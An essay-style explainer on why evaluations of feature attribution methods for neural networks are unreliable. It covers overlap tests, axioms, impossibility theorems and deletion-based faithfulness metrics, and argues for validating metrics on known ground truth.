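# Why tests of feature attribution methods failed, and the case for validating evaluation metrics on known ground truth

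## What feature attribution methods do and why they are hard to test

A feature attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each part of the input, or feature, a score for its contribution to the model's output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the columns of a loan application. For an image, the scores form a picture called a saliency map, usually a heat map laid over the original. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines such a method as a function that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers, one for each feature. People want these numbers because a neural network has too many learned weights for anyone to follow its computation by reading them.

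Most of the well-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. Once there were several, researchers needed a way to tell which ones to believe. This was hard, and a model with two features is enough to show why.

### One model, two correct answers

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + b, and the input is a = 1, b = 2, so the output is 5. We want to know how much each feature contributed to that output. One method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. This gives 3 for a and 1 for b, or (3, 1). Another method multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 for a and 1 × 2 = 2 for b, or (3, 2).

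Neither is a mistake. The scores (3, 1) describe the effect of a small change. Raising a by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising b by 0.1 raises it by 0.1. The scores (3, 2) divide the model's output of 5 between the two features, compared with an input where both are zero.

Two attribution methods can rank the same features in opposite orders because they answer different questions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that the next dollar would return more in the second investment. Multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, which shows that most of the final $115,000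 came from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the products a global one, and they think people usually want the global kind from an explanation. Anyone who ranks local and global methods on a single scale has chosen one of the two questions, perhaps without noticing.

### The methods

Eight methods recur in the tests. The oldest is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used to make saliency maps for an image classifier. They took the derivative of a class score (the number the network assigns to "dog", for example) with respect to every pixel and displayed its magnitude. They justified this by noting that, close to any image, the network behaves approximately like a linear model with these derivatives as its weights. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value,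 as in the second answer above. Its inventors wanted sharper maps, though Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the original photograph.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass that computes the gradient. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU that had a negative input. Guided Backpropagation also sets to zero every negative value that reaches a ReLU on the way back, so its maps cannot show evidence against a class.

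Integrated Gradients deals with a different weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (a black image, for instance), and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

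$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half. Multiplying it by 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

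Grad-CAM produces coarser maps. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then takes the weighted sum of the grids and keeps only the positive values. For the networks in the paper, this gave a 14 × 14 map, which can show a region but not fine detail.

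*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which distributes the output score backward through the network. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied, so that every layer's shares add up to the output (leaving bias terms aside). Ancona and colleagues proved that one version, ε-LRP, gives the same scores as gradient × input whenever all the network's nonlinear units are ReLUs, although LRP looks quite unlike a gradient method.

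The last two methods need no access to the inside of the model. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) samples inputs close to the one being explained, collects the model's outputs on them and fits a linear model that uses only a few features. The fitted coefficients are the scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting adds some uncertainty to them. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds features one at a time and scores each by the average change it causes in the model's output over all possible orders. The user has to decide how to represent absent features. One can replace them with values from a reference set, or average over the inputs that are likely given the features still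 present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two choices agree only when the features are statistically independent.

On f = 3a + b, with zero as the baseline, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP all return (3, 2), just as gradient × input does. They give different results once features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller input and so determines the output. The Shapley rule gives each feature one half because the output stays at zero until both are present. Although Sundararajan and colleagues were promoting their own method, they conceded that a preference between these results was "somewhat subjective".

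### No answer key

An engineer can test an image classifier by comparing its outputs with labels that people attached to the images. Attributions have no such labels. The label "dog" describes what is in a photograph but not which pixels the network used to classify it, since another network could reach the same answer from different pixels.

People cannot write the missing labels themselves either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Wang and colleagues add that one prediction has to determine d unknown scores. Infinitely many sets of scores fit that prediction, so every method must bring in extra conditions from outside. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts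 to asking which conditions one prefers.

Some attributions are still plainly wrong. If the toy model had a third feature c with a weight of zero, a method that ranked c first would be wrong about both what changing c would do and where the output came from. Such errors are hard to catch in a network whose formula nobody can read, so some researchers later built models whose important features they knew in advance.

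Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes (some papers call this fidelity), from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Without an answer key, it is easy to mistake plausibility for faithfulness. To show how much the two can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

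Early comparisons of the main gradient-based methods for images nonetheless gave priority to how plausible the maps looked, as Chaszczewicz (2023) found in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* She also claims that nobody had evaluated these methods quantitatively, which is too strong, since Simonyan and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues both reported error rates for locating objects. She quotes the 2017 paper on SmoothGrad, a technique that averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, as saying that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps". Ancona and colleagues had already objected that judging by eye favours whichever method matches the viewer's expectations, possibly over one that reflects the network more closely. According to a recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers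 still assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

### Model, method and metric

An evaluation metric is a rule for scoring the quality of an explanation or an attribution method. A test applies an attribution method to a model and a metric to the method's output, so a bad score can come from the model, the method or the metric.

Suppose the toy model's developers wanted a and b to count equally, but training produced 3a + b. The gradient (3, 1) will look wrong to anyone expecting (1, 1), but it is accurate, and the error is in the model. Now suppose the developers did intend 3a + b, but a bug in the attribution code swaps the scores to (1, 3). The error is then in the method. Finally, suppose the model and the attribution code are both correct, and the metric sets each feature to zero in turn and compares the drop in output with the scores. The drops are 3 and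 2, which match gradient × input but not the gradient. If the metric instead raises each feature by 0.1, the output changes by 0.3 and 0.1. That 3 to 1 ratio matches the gradient but not gradient × input, although neither method has changed.

We can check an attribution for a two-term formula by reading the formula, but we usually can't check one for a network that way. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier, reported by Ribeiro and colleagues, that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful saliency map for that classifier would highlight the snow, so it would look wrong and do badly on any metric that scores maps by how much of the highlighting falls on the animal. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from side effects of altering the image.

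Other fields have faced this problem with their own instruments, and they distinguish validity from reliability. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) defines validity as measuring what one wants to measure and reliability as getting consistent measurements. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies measurement theory to metrics for generated text, describes low validity as a source of systematic error. Testing on more images averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error. Some of the usual evidence for validity is weak. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists face validity, where the measurements look plausible, and convergent validity, where they correlate with other measurements of the same thing. But faithfulness was meant to replace plausibility as the standard,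 and agreement between metrics means little if they share a flaw. A stronger check is to compare the metric with a reference already known to be right.

### What depends on the verdicts

Developers use attributions to find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied theirs to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the team to suspect a defect in the architecture, and they confirmed it by inspecting the network. Many users cannot make such a check. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind. Clinicians in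 a survey cited by Chaszczewicz saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions. If a metric wrongly favours a method, users like these will rely on worse explanations, and a better method may drop out of use.

Researchers proposed the main tests in roughly this order:

- 2013 to 2016: comparison with the labelled object. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in 2013. By 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues were also using the "pointing game", which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the object.
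- 2015: deletion. Samek and colleagues altered the pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the model's output fell.
- 2017: axioms, properties that Sundararajan and colleagues argued every attribution method should satisfy.
- 2018: retraining, which repeats the deletion test with a model trained afresh on the altered images.
- 2018: randomization. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared attributions before and after scrambling a model's weights or its training labels.
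- 2019: known ground truth. Yang and Kim tested attribution methods on data built so that the right answer was known.
- 2020 and 2023: Tomsett and colleagues, and later Hedström and colleagues, turned to testing the metrics themselves.

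## Checking attributions against the labelled object or a list of axioms

Many image collections include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. Researchers used these in place of the missing ground truth. If a classifier outputs "dog" and the saliency map's highest scores fall on the dog, the map seems to be right. Other researchers avoided reference answers by listing properties that any good attribution method should have, called axioms, and proving which methods have them. Both approaches take little effort, but an attribution can do well on either without showing anything about how the model works.

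### How the overlap tests work

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. The tester picks a category of object that is present in a photograph, generates a saliency map for that category and finds the map's highest point. If the point lies on an object of that category, the tester counts a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for each category is

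$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final result is the average over categories. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object so that coarse maps could compete fairly. Selvaraju and colleagues pointed out that this measures only precision. In their version, the tester makes maps for the classifier's five highest-ranked classes, and a map whose highest value stays below a threshold counts as a rejection of that class.

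Large objects make the pointing game easy, so a method's score means little unless it is compared with the score from always pointing at the centre of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues included this baseline, which ignores the model. It scored 69.5% on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC07, a standard collection, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 68.1% on one of their networks. On a harder subset, where the objects were smaller and another category was also present, the baseline fell to 42.6% and LRP to 41.3%.

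Intersection-over-union (IOU) compares whole regions by dividing the area that the highlighted region and the object share by the total area they cover. If an object covers 100 pixels, the highlighting covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5, which is the usual pass mark. A saliency map has no edges, so the tester must first choose a cut-off for which pixels count as highlighted. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-off separately for each method and drew the tightest box around the remaining pixels.

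The pointing game and the box test can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one of which subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". With the GoogleNet architecture, the subtracting version won the pointing game on VOC07 by 85.1% to 79.3%. The plain version won a box test on another collection, with an error rate of 38.7% against 57.0%. Subtraction leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, which is enough to point at but too little to draw a box around. Neither test measures which version better reflects the network's computation.

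For text, people mark the words or sentences that justify the correct answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with such markings, including film reviews and yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. If a system selects passages, a selection counts as a match when its IOU with a marked passage, measured in words or word pieces, exceeds 0.5. If a method scores every word, the tester measures precision and recall at successively lower cut-off scores, which rewards methods that rank the marked words first. The markings are imperfect. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.71 for the film reviews and 0.62 for the Wikipedia questions. Annotators also often marked enough evidence to justify the answer but not all of it, so a model could score lower for using an equally good sentence that was not marked.

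### A correct map that scores zero

The snow classifier shows a flaw that all of these tests share. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the image showed snow or a light background, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Suppose we divide one of the wolf photographs into 100 squares, of which the wolf covers 30 and the snow 50. We then score two maps against the outline of the wolf:

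| | Map of the snow | Map of the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects what the classifier uses | Yes | No |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| IOU with the wolf | 0 / 80 = 0 | 30 / 30 = 1 |

The faithful map gets the lowest possible score and the unfaithful one gets the highest. Any program that finds animals could produce the unfaithful map without access to the classifier, and some real saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector.

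In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, people needed to see the snow to understand what the classifier was relying on. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Still, an overlap test would have given the explanations a lower score for highlighting the snow.

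Overlap tests implicitly assume that the model relies on the same things a person would. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a classifier that detects baseball bats by the presence of a hitter and a glove. They argue that overlap tests confuse the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. High accuracy doesn't show that a model relies on the labelled object, because a model can often reach it through accidental correlations in the data. The tests are least dependable when a model uses such correlations, and discovering them is one of the main reasons people use saliency maps.

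When Zhang and colleagues asked for a map of "sink", the highest scores fell on the faucet. They listed this as a failure, explaining that faucets and sinks often occur together. But if the network had learned to recognize sinks by their faucets, the map was right. Elsewhere in the same paper, a map for "father" falls mostly on a child, and they take that as evidence of what the classifier has learned.

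An overlap score compares an attribution map with the outline of the labelled object, and its formula does not include the model. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, imagine replacing a model with one that works differently while keeping the old explanation. The explanation would be just as plausible but no longer faithful, and its overlap score would not change.

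Some researchers in language processing accepted this early on. DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human markings shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that the model relied on the marked words, and they propose separate measures for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness, since we also want explanations of a model's mistakes. If the snow classifier labels a husky "wolf", for example, annotators can't outline a wolf because the image doesn't contain one.

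Overlap is still a good measure when the goal is to find the object. Zhang and colleagues wanted maps that could locate objects without any training on boxes, so the object's outline was the right answer to compare them against. Overlap can also be evidence of faithfulness if there is independent evidence that the model relies on the object. Suppose a classifier's output stays the same when we photograph a wolf against grass, sand and snow, but changes when we swap the wolf for a husky. A map that highlights the background is then probably wrong. Researchers can arrange such evidence by planting a feature and checking that the model uses it. Even then, a low IOU proves little, because the classifier may need only the ears, and a perfect map of the ears covers a small part of the outline. Without such evidence, a low score is a reason to investigate, since either the model or the attribution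 method could be at fault.

### Axioms as a test

An axiom needs no outlines, because one checks it by studying the mathematics of the method. Three axioms from the Integrated Gradients paper by Sundararajan and colleagues became especially well known:

- Completeness, as before: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero score. A related condition gives zero to any feature that the output never depends on.
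- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, even if their internal weights differ.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity on the flat function from the previous section, where it gives x no credit. Implementation invariance is more open to dispute. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always produce the same result, and if a faithful explanation has to describe the procedure, they need different explanations. The example also counts against a similar assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind much of the work on faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

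A useless attribution method can satisfy several axioms. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, credit Montavon with the observation that giving every pixel the same score is conservative, continuous and implementation invariant. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.8 on an image of 1,000 pixels, and each pixel gets a score of 0.0008. The scores add up to the output, so the method is conservative. If a small change to the image changes the output only slightly, the scores also change only slightly, so the method is continuous. The scores depend only on the output, so two networks with the same outputs get the same scores, which makes the method implementation invariant. But because every pixel has the same score, the map doesn't show which pixels mattered.

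Sensitivity would exclude this method, because a pixel that the model ignores would still get 0.0008. But adding axioms doesn't necessarily leave only one method. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both meet all three axioms above but divide the output of min(x₁, x₂) differently. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that methods that meet the same axioms can explain the same prediction differently, partly because there are several ways to put an axiom into practice.

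A proof also covers the method as written, but the user's numbers come from a particular program running on a particular network. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) therefore tests axioms experimentally. It uses the network itself to generate input features that force a particular output behaviour, then checks whether an attribution method satisfies the axiom on those inputs. Tomsett and colleagues go further and conclude that axioms cannot establish fidelity and that researchers have to estimate it on the model and data in question.

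### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that two popular axioms, completeness and linearity, can make attributions uninformative for some intended uses. Their results cover every method that satisfies both, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness is defined as above, except that the baseline may be a set of inputs, in which case the comparison is with the model's average output over the set. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

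Even in a model with one feature, a score that satisfies completeness may not show how the output responds to small changes in that feature. Consider three models with input x = 2 and baseline 0. Model P outputs x. Model Q rises from 0 to 4 at x = 1 and then falls by 2 for every further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 2, so completeness requires a score of 2 for both. But raising x slightly from 2 increases P's output and decreases Q's. Model R rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, so its score is 0 although its output is changing rapidly at that point. The same problem arises in models with many features if the method also satisfies linearity, because we can add up such functions, one per feature, and choose each one's slope at the input without changing any score.

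The theorems rest on two assumptions, and the example uses both. First, the class of possible models must include functions that bend as Q does, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the small neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, or there would be no room for the bend.

Suppose a user has a rule, of any kind, for deciding from the scores whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. Let p be the rule's chance of being right on the least favourable model where the output increases, and q its chance on the least favourable model where it decreases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q can't exceed 1, a limit that tossing a coin already reaches with p = q = ½. No rule can do better because models P and Q produce the same score, so the rule has to treat them alike and can only be right more often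 about P by being wrong more often about Q.

A user therefore can't infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the model is insensitive to the feature. The same limit applies when users try to identify spurious features, such as the snow, or to provide recourse by telling a rejected loan applicant what to change.

These are worst-case results, and a real network may bend much less than Q, but a user who has only the scores cannot tell whether their model does. A score of 2 is still a correct measure of how far the output at x = 2 is from the output at the baseline. Reading it as a prediction of what happens when x changes confuses two different questions, as in the example of the investor's capital.

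Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task concretely, then query the model directly. If an applicant wants to know whether another $5,000 of income would change the decision, the lender can run the model with the higher income. For small enough changes, the plain gradient also gives the right answer, even though it is not complete. But direct queries cover only the changes someone thought to try, and an altered photograph may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data.

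Defenders of axioms can reply that they were meant only as necessary conditions: a method that fails them can be rejected, but one that satisfies them isn't necessarily good. This is a fair answer to the flat map, which shows only that some lists of axioms are too short. It is a weaker answer to the impossibility theorems, where the gradient succeeds at a task on which every complete and linear method can fail. Completeness therefore can't be a necessary condition for that task. It is necessary only if the user wants to divide the output among the features.

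Jacovi and Goldberg offer a different defence, which applies to counterexamples in general. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will always diverge from the model on some inputs. If one such input were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use. This is a reasonable response to a worst-case theorem, but it means the question can't be settled by proof, because researchers would have to measure the degree of faithfulness on each model.

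## Deleting the important features and watching the output

The deletion test is the most common way to measure faithfulness on a particular model. The tester removes the features that an attribution method scored highest and records how far the model's output falls. If the output falls steeply, the method seems to have found features that the model relies on. Unlike an overlap score, the result depends on the model and doesn't require anyone to mark the right answer by hand.

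### How the test works

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the test its standard form for photographs, extending an earlier version for black-and-white pixels:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by their attribution scores.
2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random colour, run the model and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
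3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier ones altered, and continue for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.
4. Average the fall in output over all the steps and all the images.

This order is known as most relevant first (MoRF), and the average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

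Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, L is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. Ranking the most important features first makes the output fall early, so a larger AOPC is better.

Suppose a model computes 0.6p + 0.2q + 0.1r, all three features equal 1, and we delete a feature by setting it to 0. If we delete p, then q, then r, the output drops from 0.9 to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. The falls from the original output are 0 (before any deletion), 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the AOPC is their average, 0.575. A method that ranked the features in the opposite order would get falls of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and an AOPC of 0.325.

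Another version of the test deletes the least relevant features first (LeRF), and the output should then stay high until near the end. Samek and colleagues proposed the gap between the two curves as a further measure. In the example, it is 0.575 − 0.325 = 0.25. With real models, attribution methods can rank differently under the two deletion orders.

Samek and colleagues tested three methods on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the largest AOPC on every collection. Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, came second and the gradient last. On one collection, the gradient did worse than deleting squares at random. Samek and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient measures something slightly different.

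Other researchers vary the same procedure:

- The deletion score is the area under the output curve, so lower is better. In the example, the average output is 0.325, which is the original 0.9 minus the AOPC.
- The insertion score starts from an input with every feature replaced and restores the features, highest-scored first. A larger area under the curve is better.
- Comprehensiveness, from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark, is f(x) − f(x without e), where e is a set of top-scored words and f is the probability of the predicted class. Higher is better.
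- Sufficiency, from the same benchmark, is f(x) − f(e alone). Lower is better, because the selected words should be enough to keep the prediction. Testers usually average both measures over several sizes of e.
- Faithfulness correlation removes many random sets of features S and computes the correlation between the sum of the attribution scores in S and the fall f(x) − f(x without S). It uses the sizes of the scores, whereas the other measures use only their order.

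Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers on explanations often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Pixel flipping" and "selectivity", for example, both refer to versions of the deletion test.

### The fill-in value can decide the result

Most models can't run on an input with a hole in it, so the tester has to put something in place of the deleted feature. Take the model f = a + b with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and replace one feature at a time:

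| Fill-in value | Change in output from replacing a | Change in output from replacing b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

Feature a has the larger effect when the fill-in is 0, and feature b does when it is 1. If these are pixels, 0 is black and 1 is white, and painting a dark pixel black hardly changes it. All the numbers are correct, but each measures a change from a different starting point. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the AOPC as an average over a stated distribution of replacements. An AOPC is therefore incomplete unless its fill-in is stated.

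Samek and colleagues wanted a fill-in that would remove information without adding false structure or moving the image far from real photographs. In an appendix they compared four: uniformly random colours, random colours that match the statistics of real images, the average colour at that location, and a blurred copy. Blurring the most relevant squares barely lowered the output, and replacing them with the average colour did not lower it abruptly either. The two random fill-ins produced a much larger gap between the MoRF and LeRF curves, which the researchers took as a sign of a good fill-in.

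They noted that this gap also depends on the attribution method and the classifier. They compared fill-ins using only LRP maps, so the comparison shows which fill-ins best separate the squares LRP scores high from those it scores low, but not whether LRP's scores are correct.

### Features that can replace each other

Deleting a feature can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses that feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature a or feature b is present and 0 otherwise, and the input contains both. Deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one feature at a time would give both a score of zero, even though they are the only features the output depends on.

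Suppose the explanation is a alone. Its sufficiency is perfect, because keeping only a leaves the output at 1. But its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible, because b still keeps the output at 1 after a is removed. If the model instead requires both a and b, removing a takes the output from 1 to 0, which is perfect comprehensiveness, but keeping only a also gives 0, which is the worst possible sufficiency.

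Deleting features cumulatively helps with the first model, since the output falls once both a and b are gone. It helps less with the second model. If we add an irrelevant feature c, deleting in the order a, b, c or a, c, b takes the output to 0 at the first step. Both orders get the same AOPC, even though a, c, b ranks c above b, which the model needs.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model on a reading test where each question comes with a passage and four possible answers. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model gave the same answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. They concluded that the model did not need the question in these cases, which seems right. But the model may still use the question when it is there. The passage and the answers may contain the same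 clue as the question, just as b contains the same clue as a.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is outside the model's training distribution. The best-known objection to testing a model on such inputs, from Hooker and colleagues, is that performance could fall either because information is missing or because the altered input is unfamiliar.

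Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this is not quite the right objection. If we test one trained model, we know why its output fell: we replaced some features, and this model responds to the replacement that way. Training on such inputs would have produced a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data to treat as evidence. On inputs outside the training distribution, the model had no data to learn from, so its output depends heavily on the designer's settings and the random initialization. An attribution or metric based on such outputs therefore doesn't reflect what people think it does. They call this social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

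Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in the word list. Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Nothing in the data determines the output for the mask symbol, so one run might give it 0.5 and the other 0.9. The importance of "excellent" is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

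I think this is the stronger version of the argument, but it depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who wants to know how a classifier behaves when part of a camera fails is asking about off-distribution inputs, so the raw output is the right thing to measure.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much the fill-in matters for text. They trained two kinds of language model, with ten random starts each, to judge the sentiment of film reviews or whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways and recorded the loss of accuracy. Using the mask symbol and leaving the words in place while blocking the model's access to them did best. The largest gap between the better of these two and the third-best option ranged from 1.61 to 5.48 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Replacing the words with vectors of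 zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask symbol. Averaging over plausible substitute words sounds the most natural, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

They read higher accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs were less strange to the model. This is reasonable, since they removed the same words each time, but accuracy can also stay high because a fill-in doesn't remove all the information. Blurring would have scored very well by that standard in Samek and colleagues' experiment, where it failed because the network could still recognize the image.

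### Training on masked inputs

If the problem is that the model never learned from inputs with missing features, one remedy is to train it on them. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and almost eliminated the differences between fill-ins.

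Training with missing words also changed how the attribution methods ranked on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. On the sentence-comparison task, Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words that nearly always fixes the prediction, scored 11.93 on the ordinary models, and LIME scored 20.00. On the models trained with missing words, the order reversed, with Anchors at 30.96 and LIME at 27.08. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. Comprehensiveness scores also generally fell, which suggests that off-distribution inputs had inflated them. However, part of the change may be real, because the retrained models may rely on different words.

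This remedy is available only to someone who controls the training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built it into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, from the start. The model trains by filling in masked words, with anywhere from none to all of the words masked, so it learns that a mask means "no information here". Masked text is therefore familiar to the model, but when two words can stand in for each other, masking only one will still hide its importance. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

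Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, propose a remedy for models that already exist. The tester makes a copy of the model and trains it a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction β of the input. The tester then takes the s features with the highest attribution scores and removes a random selection of them, never exceeding the same limit. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy:

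$$\text{FFid}^{+} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \Big( \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] - P\big(f(\tilde{x}_i) = y_i\big) \Big)$$

In this formula, f is the adapted copy, T is the set of test inputs, yᵢ is the correct label and x̃ᵢ is the input after the random removal. For an input with d features, the test removes either αs or βd of them, whichever is smaller, where α is a fraction that the tester chooses. With 1,000 pixels, β = 0.1, s = 300 and α = 0.5, αs is 150 and βd is 100, so the test removes 100 pixels. A companion score, FFid⁻, is computed by removing low-scored features in the same way.

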